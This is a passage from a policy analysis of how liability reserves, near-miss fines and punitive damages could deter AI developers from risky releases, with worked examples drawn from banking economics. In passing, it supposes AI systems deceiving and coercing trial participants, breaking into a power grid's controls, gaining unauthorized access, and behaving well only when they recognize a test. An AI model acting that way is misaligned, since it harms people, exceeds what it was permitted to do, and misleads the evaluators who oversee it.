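Kim and Koh also found that the requirement should be at least as high when companies may meet it with insurance as when they may not, and that allowing insurance tends to benefit society. This result applies poorly to ordinary liability insurance. In their equations, the insurer pays the full agreed sum after any accident, so a company that limits the harm keeps what is left after damages. Ordinary liability insurance pays only the damages, which gives the policyholder much less reason to limit them.

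### How testing affects the choice of system

Whether more testing leads to bolder releases depends on how much of the danger tests can remove. In the running example, let a be the chance of an accident before any testing, so that the chance after spending x million dollars is a·exp(−x/10). A developer with R million dollars at stake then spends

x = 10·ln(a·R/10)

and leaves an accident probability of 10/R, whatever the value of a. A bolder system gets more testing and ends up no more likely to cause an accident. Tripling a from 10% to 30% costs the developer about $11 million in extra testing, and that price is the same with a $1 billion reserve as with a $10 billion one. A larger reserve makes accidents rarer here, but it does not discourage boldness. It doesn't need to, provided that tests can remove the added danger and the bolder system would do no more damage in an accident.

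Compulsory testing can lead a developer to release a riskier system. Suppose a developer with a $1 billion reserve could earn an extra $10 million from a system that, with the same testing, is three times as likely to cause an accident. It chooses the safer system because the extra testing for the riskier one would cost $11 million. A regulator then orders it to spend $33 million on testing instead of the $23 million it would have chosen. With that testing already required, switching to the riskier system raises the developer's expected damages from $3.7 million to $11 million. This $7.3 million increase is less than the extra $10 million it would earn, so it releases the riskier system. The chance of an accident rises from 1% before the order to 1.1%. If the developer had kept to the safer system, the order would have cut that chance to 0.37%.

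Tests that inform the release decision can also raise or lower the risk a developer takes. Take the earlier example of a model that earns $500 million and is dangerous one time in ten, with a test that costs $20 million and misses half of all dangerous models. Without the test, a developer with $1 billion at stake would release the model and expect to make $400 million. With the test, it expects to make $405 million, so it has a reason to test, and testing cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%.

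With $6 billion at stake, the same developer would not release the model untested, because it would expect to lose $100 million. If it can test the model first, it expects to earn $155 million by releasing any model that passes, and the chance of an accident rises from zero to 5%. If an accident costs $10 billion, the expected harm is $500 million, more than the $475 million the releases bring in. An imperfect test therefore reduces risk if the developer would have released the model without it, but adds risk if the developer would not have. A more accurate test helps in both cases, but a regulator who cannot judge the quality of a test cannot tell which effect to expect.

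### When effort and risk are both hidden

There appears to be no formal model of AI developers that must hold a minimum reserve when outsiders can observe neither their testing nor the risks they choose, whether or not extreme outcomes carry extra penalties. Any analysis of this case has to combine separate results, mostly about banks and other companies that use outside money.

*Optimal Leverage and Aggregate Investment* (Biais and Casamatta, 1999) comes closest to modeling the two hidden choices. In its model, managers must exert effort that investors cannot observe, and can also switch to riskier ventures that are less profitable on average. If the temptation to switch is the more severe problem, a mix of debt and equity gives managers the right incentives. If motivating effort is the more severe problem, the contract also needs stock options. Companies should borrow less as the temptation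 to switch grows, and more as effort becomes harder to motivate.

Getting a manager to work hard and discouraging them from gambling call for different treatment of gains and losses. A manager who keeps everything above a fixed debt payment has a strong reason to work hard, but also to gamble, since the lenders bear the worst losses. A reserve funded by owners exposes more of their own money to those losses, so it helps discourage gambling. Stock options can undo some of this effect, because an employee with an option to buy shares at today's price gets nothing from it whether the shares fall by 10% or by 90%. A developer could therefore hold a large reserve while the people who decide on releases have little to lose.

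*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a technology company whose engineer knows more than the company about a new feature and decides whether to run an experiment on it. The feature launches if the noisy result is good enough. The engineer shares in the feature's long-run value, but if it proves harmful, the company can charge the engineer only up to a fixed sum. Because some bad features pass by luck and the engineer's losses are capped, an experiment that loses money on average can still be profitable for the engineer. If the feature's known default value alone justifies the cost of the experiment, and the cap on charges is low, none of the simple contracts the paper considers guarantees the company any share of the achievable profit. An AI developer that releases whatever passes a noisy safety test, and can lose only its reserve, is in much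 the same position as the engineer.

*Dynamic Moral Hazard and Risk-Shifting Incentives in a Leveraged Firm* links a manager's pay to the risks shareholders want to take. In its model, a company owes money to bondholders, and its shareholders must motivate a manager whose effort they cannot observe. After good results, the best contract lets shareholders relax the manager's incentives, which makes success worth even more to them and increases their appetite for risk. Risk-taking in the model does not rise or fall steadily with debt, so a regulator should be wary of assuming that each extra dollar of owners' money reduces risk by a similar amount.

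Raising the money for a reserve can also weaken insiders' effort. *Capital Requirements, Market Power, and Risk-Taking in Banking* (Repullo, 2002) summarizes a result by Besanko and Kanatas (1996) about banks that choose both their investments and how hard to monitor them. Higher capital requirements may reduce monitoring enough to increase overall risk, because insiders who sell shares to raise the capital keep a smaller part of what their effort earns.

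Suppose founders own all of an AI company worth $2 billion, and a disaster would wipe it out. They raise a $1 billion reserve by selling a third of the enlarged company at a fair price. In a disaster they would now lose two-thirds of $3 billion, which is still $2 billion, so the reserve gives them no new personal reason to avoid one. But they now receive only two-thirds of any other value their work adds to the company. If careful supervision takes time and effort they value at $1 million and adds $1.2 million to the value of the business, their share of the gain is now $800,000, so supervising carefully leaves them $200,000 worse off. This dilution matters less for tests the company pays for, because new shareholders share the cost as well as the benefit. It matters most for care that insiders must take themselves, such as reading an alarming result closely or accepting a delay that costs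 them a bonus.

A record of past accidents can partly replace money held in advance. *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) models a manager who starts with no money, could not cover a large loss, and can make such losses less frequent through hidden effort. The best contract promises pay after a long enough period without losses and cuts the value of that promise after each loss. The cut must be at least the private benefit of shirking divided by the increase in the accident rate that shirking causes. This is another form of the gamble condition, where g is the benefit of shirking and q is the increase in the accident rate.

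Suppose a developer saves $10 million a year by skimping on safety, and skimping raises the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 3%. An accident must then cost the developer at least $500 million to deter skimping. If its expected future earnings are worth $800 million, a $500 million loss leaves it with only $300 million to lose, which is too little to deter skimping again. In the model, the solution is to shrink the business to 60% of its size. Skimping then saves only $6 million a year, and the risk of losing $300 million is enough to deter it. The business can expand only after a long enough period without losses.

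An AI regulator could copy this by tying permission to train or serve larger models to a developer's safety record. This approach works best for accidents that society can survive and learn from. A developer's first serious accident might be an extreme one, and shrinking the developer afterwards would then be too late. Biais and colleagues also gave the manager only one hidden choice, the effort to prevent losses, so their contract does not address a developer that secretly picks a system with a worse possible outcome.

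Watching a company's results does not reveal such a choice either. In *Moral Hazard in Dynamic Risk Management*, Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi (2015) considered an investor who continuously watches the value of a portfolio that someone else manages. The investor can work out the portfolio's total risk from its fluctuations, but not how the manager has divided it among different sources. An AI regulator would usually know even less, because rare disasters leave no regular fluctuations to measure. A developer with a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a developer ten times safer has about a 99% chance. Ten years without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that a developer is the safer of the two.

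### Future profits at stake

A developer that a disaster would put out of business loses its future profits as well as its reserve. If those profits are worth V today, it refuses the gamble when

q·(R + V) ≥ g

Valuable future business can therefore partly substitute for a reserve. Banking economists call V the franchise value. In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) argued that capital requirements can reduce franchise value and so encourage the gambling they are meant to prevent.

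In their model, banks compete for insured deposits and choose between a prudent investment and a gamble. The gamble pays more if it succeeds but less on average. A regulator cannot see the choice, but closes any bank that cannot repay its depositors. A bank invests prudently if the immediate gain from gambling is smaller than the future profits it expects to lose. Without regulation, strong enough competition makes profits so thin that every bank gambles and holds no capital.

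A capital requirement has two opposite effects on gambling. It discourages gambling because owners have more of their own money to lose. But capital costs more than the prudent investment earns, so holding it lowers future profits, and owners have less future profit to lose if the bank fails. Hellmann and colleagues showed that the second effect is larger when banks care enough about the future. They found that a high enough requirement can still stop gambling, but that combining a lower requirement with a limit on deposit interest rates always does better, because the limit protects banks' profits.

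Suppose an AI developer's owners want a 10% return and the reserve sits in a safe account that earns 4%. Each $1 billion of reserve then costs them $60 million a year, which reduces the value of future profits by $600 million. A disaster that closes the company also ends that yearly cost, so $1 billion of reserve adds only $400 million to what the owners stand to lose. If their future profits would otherwise be worth $4 billion, the reserve must be $2.5 billion for them to refuse the $50 million gamble. Without the yearly cost, $1 billion would be enough.

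In this example, unlike in the banking model, a reserve always gives the developer some added incentive to avoid risk. A bank in the model invests its capital in the gamble and earns more on it if the gamble succeeds. A segregated reserve earns 4% whether or not the developer's gamble succeeds, so it does not increase the gain from success.

Repullo challenged the banking result. In his model, banks sit around a circle and depositors find it costly to travel to a distant one, which gives each bank some power over its customers. When the regulator raises the capital requirement, all banks pay lower interest, and depositors bear the whole cost. Banks' future profits stay the same, so the only remaining effect of the capital is to discourage risky investment, and a high enough requirement makes prudent banking possible. Repullo also found that setting lower requirements for prudent investments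 achieves this with less capital. Limits on deposit rates widen the range of conditions in which banks can be prudent, but they do not always work.

| Value of future profits | Reserve needed if the developer bears the holding cost | Reserve needed if customers bear it |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| $2 billion | $7.5 billion | $3 billion |

The column that applies to an AI developer depends on whether its competitors must also hold a reserve. If they all must hold a similar one, developers can raise prices to cover the cost, as in Repullo's model. If some are exempt, perhaps because they are in another country, a developer that raised its prices would lose customers. In both columns, halving future profits triples the reserve needed. A price war among AI companies could therefore make a requirement too low, even if it was adequate when the regulator set it. Limiting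 competition would make the requirement more effective, but customers would pay higher prices, and the remaining companies would have an incentive to exaggerate the danger from new ones.

A reserve also loses its effect as claims build up against it. Hellmann and colleagues describe banks "gambling on resurrection", taking large risks because only a big win can save them. A developer with a $1 billion reserve and $900 million of likely claims has $100 million left to lose. If its future profits are also in doubt, it would accept a 1% chance of disaster for any gain over $1 million. Hellmann and colleagues avoid this problem in their model by assuming that the regulator closes insolvent banks at once. An AI regulator would need a similar power to halt new releases until the developer had refilled its reserve.

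### Racing

The reserve needed to deter a developer from releasing a riskier model also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose one of two evenly matched developers releases a riskier model. The other soon responds, so the first earns only an extra $50 million. But a developer that stays cautious while its rival takes the risk loses $1 billion in business. With a 1% chance of disaster, a developer needs a $5 billion reserve to stay cautious if its rival is cautious, and $100 billion if its rival is not.

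Both developers are bold if each holds less than $5 billion, and cautious if each holds more than $100 billion. Between those amounts, they can either both stay bold or both stay cautious, because each does best by copying the other. A $10 billion requirement might therefore keep rivals cautious if they trust each other to be careful, but fail to end a race that has already begun. If the requirement covered only one developer, its rival would not have the same reason to be cautious.

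Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, found the same three-part pattern in a much more detailed model of an AI race, though their model has no reserves or liability. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. When it is high, the only equilibrium is "pacing", in which the leader pauses to let safety or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both equilibria are possible. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms favor pacing.

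In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the fear of losing future profits discourages risk-taking, as a reserve does in the gamble condition. A reserve would add to what the firms lose in a disaster, so it should make pacing easier to sustain, although Fudenberg and Koh do not analyze this. The effect would be smaller if courts made only one firm pay, since the other would have no more to lose than before.

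Secrecy makes it harder to keep developers from racing, because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the two-developer example, if secrecy raised the gain from racing ahead from $50 million to $300 million, the reserve needed to keep developers cautious would rise from $5 billion to $30 billion. Requiring developers to disclose their internal capabilities could be a much cheaper way to reduce racing than asking them to hold another $25 billion.

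A developer that has fallen behind may be the hardest to restrain, because it has less future profit to protect and more to gain from a risky release. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect of falling behind in a simplified race. If so, a uniform reserve would have the least influence on the developer most tempted to take risks.

A limit on what developers may build does not depend on their beliefs or their position in the race. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer that privately learns about a technology's harms and benefits while developing it, and a regulator that does not know what the developer might learn. In this model, a tax that rises steadily with research can fail very badly, because each period without a disaster makes the developer just optimistic enough to continue when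 the regulator would want it to stop. The regulator gets the best guarantee by charging a fixed fee and then letting the developer experiment freely up to a hard limit, which the regulator moves only as its own view of the danger changes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not consider liability after an accident, but a reserve has the same weakness as their tax. Its effect depends on the developer's own estimate of q, which may fall with every release that goes well. A hard limit on the most dangerous systems would prohibit the gambles that a reserve cannot deter, and the reserve would still encourage testing below that limit. But the regulator would need to be able to tell when a developer had reached the limit.

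## Penalties for extreme outcomes and for near misses

If a regulator cannot tell when a developer has reached a hard limit, it might instead threaten a tail penalty, a sanction beyond compensation that applies only to extreme outcomes. But after such an outcome, the developer has usually already lost everything the law can take.

The bolder release described earlier earns an extra $50 million and has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. If the developer holds $1.67 billion, the best reserve size in the running example when holding the money costs 3% a year, its expected loss from the gamble is $16.7 million, so it still comes out $33.3 million ahead on average. A further $50 billion fine would make no difference, because damages would already take the whole reserve. To deter the gamble, a penalty must add $33.3 million of expected losses beyond the reserve.

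### When a developer would actually pay

A tail penalty can draw on the reserve if victims can prove less damage than the reserve would cover, which could happen even after a very large disaster. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular model, and that judges sometimes limit liability because it would be enormous. The law also undervalues deaths. Weil, a law professor, told Filan (2024) in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that almost no US state awards damages for what a life was worth to the person who lost it.

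If victims of the $100 billion disaster could prove only $1 billion of damage, a penalty could take the remaining $670 million of the developer's reserve. The developer's expected loss would rise from $10 million to $16.7 million, and it would still gamble. Such a penalty takes the whole reserve but cannot take more than that.

Extra money pledged for the purpose can add a penalty for extreme outcomes. The founders or a parent company might guarantee another $3.33 billion, payable only after such an outcome. This would deter a risky release as well as a $5 billion reserve would, and might tie up less cash. But the guarantor must still have the money after the disaster, so a pledge of the developer's own shares would be a poor choice. The loss must also fall on someone who can influence the release. A catastrophe bond doesn't meet this condition, because the losses fall on outside investors.

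The threat of losing a license to operate deters the gamble only if the license is worth at least $3.33 billion, which brings the total at stake to $5 billion. A struggling developer with a license worth $1 billion would still gamble. Revocation also adds no deterrence if the disaster would have destroyed the business anyway. And if a government depends on the developer's models, the developer may doubt that it would lose its license.

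Forfeited shares and clawed-back pay affect the people who decide what to launch. If an executive earns an extra $1 million by launching a bolder version that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the executive must stand to lose $100 million in a disaster to have reason to refuse. A founder may own that much in shares, but most employees do not, and having to return the bonus after a disaster would cost them only $10,000 on average. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, complain that managers collect bonuses in good years without paying anything back in bad ones.

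### Fining near misses

A fine can be much smaller if it applies to a more common event. A near miss is an incident that does little or no damage but shows that much larger harm was possible, such as when a model breaks into a power company's control system but is stopped before it cuts off any electricity. Suppose 10% of bold releases lead to a near miss and no cautious ones do. A fine of $333 million per near miss then adds the missing $33.3 million. If 2% of cautious releases also lead to near misses, choosing the bold version raises the chance of one by only 8 percentage points, so the fine must be $417 million.

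These figures assume that the developer refills its reserve after each fine. If it paid a $333 million fine from the reserve and did not replace the money, only $1.33 billion would remain. The next gamble would then carry expected losses of $46.7 million, and the developer would take it. Refilling the reserve also leaves more money available for later victims.

Fines for near misses can encourage safety spending too. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose among three safety programs.

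| Cost of the program | Remaining risk of catastrophe | Cost plus the developer's expected liability | Cost plus expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the cheapest program, and no fine for the catastrophe itself can change that. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a reason to choose a better program, because a jury might then find that it took reasonable care and is not liable. But the developer's expected liability under the cheapest program is only $50 million, so avoiding it could justify spending $40 million more on the middle program, but not $190 million more on the best one.

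Suppose near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes under each program. With strict liability and a fine of just over $300 million per near miss, the developer would choose the middle program. It would choose the best program only if the fine exceeded $3.25 billion.

### Which outcomes to punish

*Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström 1979) shows that when nobody else can see an agent's effort, the agent's payment should depend on any signal that adds information about that effort. It also shows that a signal's value depends on how much more likely the signal is under one choice than another. By the same reasoning, an incident is better grounds for a fine if it is much more likely when a developer neglects safety than when it takes care.

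| Event that triggers the fine | Chance after a bold release | Chance after a cautious release | Fine needed | Average fine per cautious release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 1% | 0% | $3,333 million beyond the reserve | None |
| Near miss, only after bold releases | 10% | 0% | $333 million | None |
| Near miss, sometimes after cautious releases | 10% | 2% | $417 million | $8 million |
| Minor malfunction | 50% | 45% | $667 million | $300 million |

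A disaster is strong evidence that a release was bold, but the developer cannot pay the fine. Minor malfunctions are common but weak evidence of a bold release, so if they were fined, careful developers would pay almost as much as reckless ones. Penalizing near misses can be a useful compromise if they are much more common after bold releases than after cautious ones.

Good results can also be evidence of a bad choice. In *Limited Liability and Incentive Contracting with Ex-ante Action Choices*, Innes (1990) considered an agent with limited liability who chooses only how hard to work. High profits are then the best evidence of effort, so the agent should keep most of the gains when profits are high. But if the agent can also choose a riskier project, high profits may come from a gamble that has not yet gone wrong.

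Taleb and Sandis describe how someone who is judged on past performance and protected from losses can profit by choosing a strategy that produces steady gains and a rare, enormous loss, and collecting rewards until the loss arrives. An AI developer that releases models much faster than its rivals, with no reported incidents, may have better engineers, or it may have skipped the slowest safety tests.

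A regulator could respond by taking part of any suspiciously high profits. If it took two-thirds of the extra $50 million from the bold release, the developer would gain only $16.7 million by taking the risk, and its existing reserve would be just enough to deter it. The levy would deter the developer as much as a $333 million fine for near misses. But the regulator would have to distinguish profits due to extra risk from profits due to a better product, and a mistake would punish useful innovation, so unusual success is a better reason to inspect a developer than to fine it.

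### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Courts could penalize some near misses through punitive damages. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes awarding them when an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, but in a way that reveals a risk of harm too large to compensate. The developer would pay for that risk in advance because nobody could collect full damages after harm that large.

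*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives and coerces people into taking a dangerous drug. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil's original paper suggests sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund, which would reduce the participants' windfall without reducing what the developer pays.

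The $2 billion award is too small if the incident was unlikely. If it had a 10% chance of happening, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to equal the expected harm.

Weil's formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can correct for this. The punitive award S to a plaintiff is

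S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

N is the expected harm too large to compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's own damages, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. In the example, a 10% chance of $10 million of harm makes C_T $1 million, so the awards add up to the required $20 billion. But Weil suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system has actually done. C_T would then be $10 million, and the awards would again total only $2 billion.

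The last term measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of E_P across all compensable harms. Suppose a system causes equal harm through deception (E_P = 1) and billing errors (E_P = 0.2). Victims of deception would receive five-sixths of the punitive damages, so the developer would have more reason to fix the deception than the billing errors.

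N should reflect what a reasonable developer would have known at the time of release. Weil suggests that evaluators identify ways the system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether the system is capable of each and how likely it would be to act that way. The incident can help them decide what to examine, but they should not raise their estimate of N just because it happened.

The approach depends on how often near misses occur. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil explains that punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only up to ten times that sum if there are ten. The $50 million gamble has ten near misses per disaster, so the fine for each would have to be $10 billion to make the developer bear the full expected harm. The $333 million fine works because the developer has only $50 million to gain.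 If the gamble were worth $1 billion, the fine would have to be $9.8 billion, almost six times the reserve.

### Legal objections

US courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages. Weil wants to remove this requirement for AI cases because a careful developer can still create a risk it could never pay for. Economists have long argued that punitive damages should correct for weak deterrence, but Weil admits that courts have not adopted this view and probably won't. A state legislature could change the rule, but he notes that laws reforming liability almost always restrict it.

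Ramakrishnan thinks existing law already covers some of these cases, because a developer that released a dangerous model and then argued it had no way to reduce the danger would invite punitive damages. But punishment based only on what the developer knew would discourage testing, as negligence liability can. Weil's proposal is better in this respect because it would also base punishment on what the developer should have known.

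The size of the awards is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely satisfy due process. In the clinical trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil replies that some precedents allow high ratios, and that a statute warning developers in advance might ease the constitutional concern. If courts kept to a ratio of nine to one, a developer would pay $333 million in total only if a near miss caused $33 million of provable damage. An incident that injured nobody would lead to no award, so a regulator would need its own power to fine the developer for it.

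Critics also doubt that juries can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil answers that regulators must make similar estimates before they have seen the system fail, and that juries can hear from experts on both sides. He told Filan that individual errors matter little if awards are right on average.

That answer is weaker when the developer cannot pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $1.5 billion, but juries are equally likely to choose $500 million or $2.5 billion. A developer with $1.67 billion would pay only $1.08 billion on average, because it could not pay the larger award in full. A fixed schedule of fines would avoid this problem. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a formula based on how many warning signs an incident shows. Weil objects that the signs are hard to classify as present or absent and that the formula gives them equal weight.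 He would accept a fixed formula, however, if researchers could develop a good one.

### Hidden near misses and bad luck

Often only the developer knows that a near miss has happened. If it faces a $333 million fine for reporting one and a 20% chance of discovery if it stays silent, the penalty for concealment must be at least $1.67 billion to make reporting worthwhile. That would take the developer's whole reserve, so if discovery were any less likely, the reserve would be too small to cover the penalty needed.

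Fines could also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic might have searched fewer transcripts for cases of unauthorized access if each discovery could have cost it $333 million. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep logs, protecting employees who report incidents, and reducing fines for incidents that developers report themselves. But the reduced fine must still be large enough to deter the gamble.

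Ramakrishnan notes that victims of a cyberattack may struggle to prove which model the attacker used if its weights are public, whereas a developer that provides access through its own servers can log each use. Liability can therefore make releasing the weights more attractive, even though it is riskier. He argues that negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a court may count an unjustifiably risky release against the developer.

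Even honest developers may prevent near misses without preventing disasters. Suppose a $10 million patch cuts near misses from 10% to 2% but leaves the 1% chance of disaster unchanged. With a $333 million fine, the developer would pay $10 million for the patch and expect to lose $6.7 million in fines and $16.7 million from its reserve. The total is $33.3 million, so the $50 million gamble becomes profitable again. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might eliminate warning signs this way. He proposes giving heavy weight to the last term of his formula, but a court would have to know which fixes reduce the catastrophic risk.

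Some dangerous systems might produce few near misses. Weil told Filan that a system with narrow goals might reveal its misalignment early, while a more patient one might wait until it could do much greater harm. If only 0.5% of bold releases led to a near miss, the fine for a near miss would have to be $6.7 billion, twice the penalty needed for the disaster.

Fines also punish bad luck. With a 2% chance of a near miss, a cautious developer still risks a $417 million fine on each release. A small company might abandon a useful product because it could not survive the fine. An investigation can help by separating carelessness from bad luck. If it cleared half of the cautious developers and none of the bold ones, the required fine would fall to $370 million, and the average cost of a cautious release would fall from $8.3 million to $3.7 million. The government could also return $3.7 million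 to developers for every release, which would remove the average cost to cautious developers without making the bold choice more attractive.

### Staking money on compliance

A developer could also risk money on its test results, before anyone suffers harm. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that sees only a sample of a system's behavior, while the developer knows how the system behaves in general. The developer pays a fee C and chooses a license from a menu. The license determines how much the developer may earn, up to a maximum M, depending on the evidence the regulator later collects.

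The simplest license charges a fee C and pays M if the system passes a test and nothing if it fails. Suppose C is $100 million and M is $2 billion. A provider with a 5% chance of passing expects to receive $100 million, which only recovers its fee, so it has no reason to enter. A provider with an 80% chance expects to receive $1.6 billion and enters. The regulator therefore needs a test that non-compliant systems pass no more than 5% of the time, which is C divided by M.

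Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu can keep out every non-compliant provider while remaining profitable for every compliant one if and only if the non-compliant patterns of behavior form a closed, convex set, known as a credal set. The set is convex if any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant, and closed if it includes its boundary.

The mixture condition rules out many ordinary checklists. Suppose a system must refuse more than 89% of dangerous requests about hacking and more than 89% about biological weapons. One model refuses 80% of the hacking requests and all of the biological ones, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each request to one of them at random refuses 90% of both kinds and passes without improving either model. A menu that made both models unprofitable would also make the mixture unprofitable, because the mixture's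 expected earnings are the average of theirs.

The regulator can prohibit all such mixtures as well, but this will exclude some providers that meet the original rule. Alternatively, it can set a requirement for a weighted average of the scores, which satisfies the mixture condition but allows a good score in one area to offset a bad one in another. That would be a poor choice if failure in either area could cause a disaster.

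Singh and colleagues also tested a license that adjusts a provider's permitted earnings after each result. The earnings are multiplied by the probability of that result if the model is compliant, as the provider claims, divided by its probability under the closest non-compliant alternative. In an experiment on classifying birds, the fee was 15 and the maximum was 250. For a model that relied heavily on whether the background was land or water, permitted earnings never covered the fee. They reached the maximum for a model trained to rely less on the background.

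The same mathematics can describe penalties, with M as the most a provider can lose. For an AI developer, that limit would again be its reserve or whatever else it had pledged. The proof also assumes that providers act rationally and know how their own systems behave. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would produce misleading evidence. A sample of ordinary behavior may also provide almost no information about rare disasters.

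### Developers who discount the tail

An overconfident developer may stake money on an unsafe system. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that liability could lead to the winner's curse described earlier. Weil would address this by requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious insurer also has to judge the risk.

Near-miss fines can deter a developer that underestimates the chance of disaster but not the chance of near misses. The optimistic developer puts the chance of disaster at 0.2%, so it would need a $25 billion reserve to refuse the $50 million gamble. If it correctly expects near misses after 10% of bold releases, a fine of $467 million per near miss would deter it. If it expected them after only 2%, the fine would have to be $2.3 billion.

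A developer is more likely to correct a mistake about near misses than one about disasters, because near misses happen more often. After ten bold releases, it has a 65% chance of having seen at least one near miss, but only about a 10% chance of having seen a disaster. Regulators could help by sharing incident data across the industry, so each developer could learn from its rivals' near misses as well as its own.

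Making executives risk more of their own wealth is a less reliable remedy. Taleb and Sandis acknowledge that overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies may take more risk as a result. They still favor personal exposure, partly because losses eventually drive reckless people out of business. When the outcome is extreme, that may happen only after the disaster. Fines for near misses could stop a reckless developer earlier, provided it must refill its reserve before releasing another model.

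## How large a reserve should be and what it costs

A larger reserve leads a developer to test more, but it ties up money that could be used elsewhere. The best size depends on the cost of leaving that money idle and on whether the regulator wants to influence only testing or also which system the developer chooses.

### The best size for testing alone

Let k be the yearly cost of holding one dollar in reserve, and suppose each release needs the reserve for one year. With R million dollars at stake, the developer in the running example spends 10·ln(R/100) on testing and leaves an expected harm of 100,000/R. The total cost to society, in millions, is

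10·ln(R/100) + 100,000/R + k·R

Damages are not a separate item because they only move money from the developer to the victims. The total is lowest where one more dollar of reserve adds as much to the cost of testing and holding as it takes off the expected harm:

10/R + k = 100,000/R²

Solving for R gives

R = (√(100 + 400,000·k) − 10) / 2k

If k is 3%, the square root is 110 and the best reserve is $1.67 billion. The developer then spends $28 million on testing, compared with $46 million if reserves were free.

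| Yearly cost per dollar held | Best reserve | Testing | Expected harm | Cost of holding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 billion | $46 million | $10 million | None | $56 million |
| 1% | $2.7 billion | $33 million | $37 million | $27 million | $97 million |
| 3% | $1.67 billion | $28 million | $60 million | $50 million | $138 million |
| 8% | $1.06 billion | $24 million | $95 million | $85 million | $203 million |

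Even a 1% holding cost cuts the best reserve by almost three-quarters. A regulator doesn't need to find the best size exactly, because at a 3% holding cost, a reserve half or twice that size raises the total cost by less than $30 million. Requiring the full $10 billion would raise the total to $356 million, most of it the cost of holding idle money.

The best reserve also depends on how long the money is held and how many releases it covers. If victims can bring claims for three years and each release needs its own reserve for that whole period, the holding cost per release triples to 9% and the best reserve falls to $1 billion. If one reserve covers three releases a year, the cost per release falls to 1% and the best reserve rises to $2.7 billion. This last estimate ignores the small chance that two accidents draw on the same money.

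### Adding the choice of system

The developer may also be tempted by the $50 million gamble with a 1% chance of disaster, which it refuses only if it has at least $5 billion at stake. With any smaller reserve, it would take the gamble, resulting in an expected net loss of $950 million.

| Reserve | Testing, ordinary harm and holding | Net loss from the gamble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.67 billion | $138 million | $950 million | $1,088 million |
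| $4 billion | $182 million | $950 million | $1,132 million |
| $5 billion | $209 million | None | $209 million |
| $10 billion | $356 million | None | $356 million |

Raising the reserve from $1.67 billion to $5 billion costs $71 million and prevents a loss of $950 million. A $4 billion reserve is worse than a $1.67 billion one, because it leaves more money idle without stopping the developer from gambling.

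A regulator will rarely know whether a developer has such an option, but the larger reserve is worth its cost if the chance that the developer has one is at least 7.5% ($71 million divided by $950 million). So a regulator who cannot see how much risk the developer is choosing should usually ask for a much larger reserve than the testing formula suggests.

Each extra dollar the developer could gain from the gamble raises the reserve needed to deter it by $100, and the annual cost of holding that reserve by $3. Once the gain reaches about $270 million, the necessary $27 billion reserve costs as much as it saves. A ban on the riskiest systems would then be cheaper, if the regulator could enforce it. Fines for near misses can also replace part of the reserve, provided the regulator learns of them.

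*Bank Capital Regulation with and without State-Contingent Penalties* (2000) reaches a similar conclusion about banks that hide how carefully they screen borrowers and how risky their portfolios are. Adding fines that depend on results can significantly lower the capital a regulator must require. The best fines fall on extremely high returns, like the levy on suspicious profits discussed earlier. Without fines, the best capital requirement often falls and then rises as the value of a bank's future business increases, so a regulator should not assume that a more valuable company always needs a smaller reserve.

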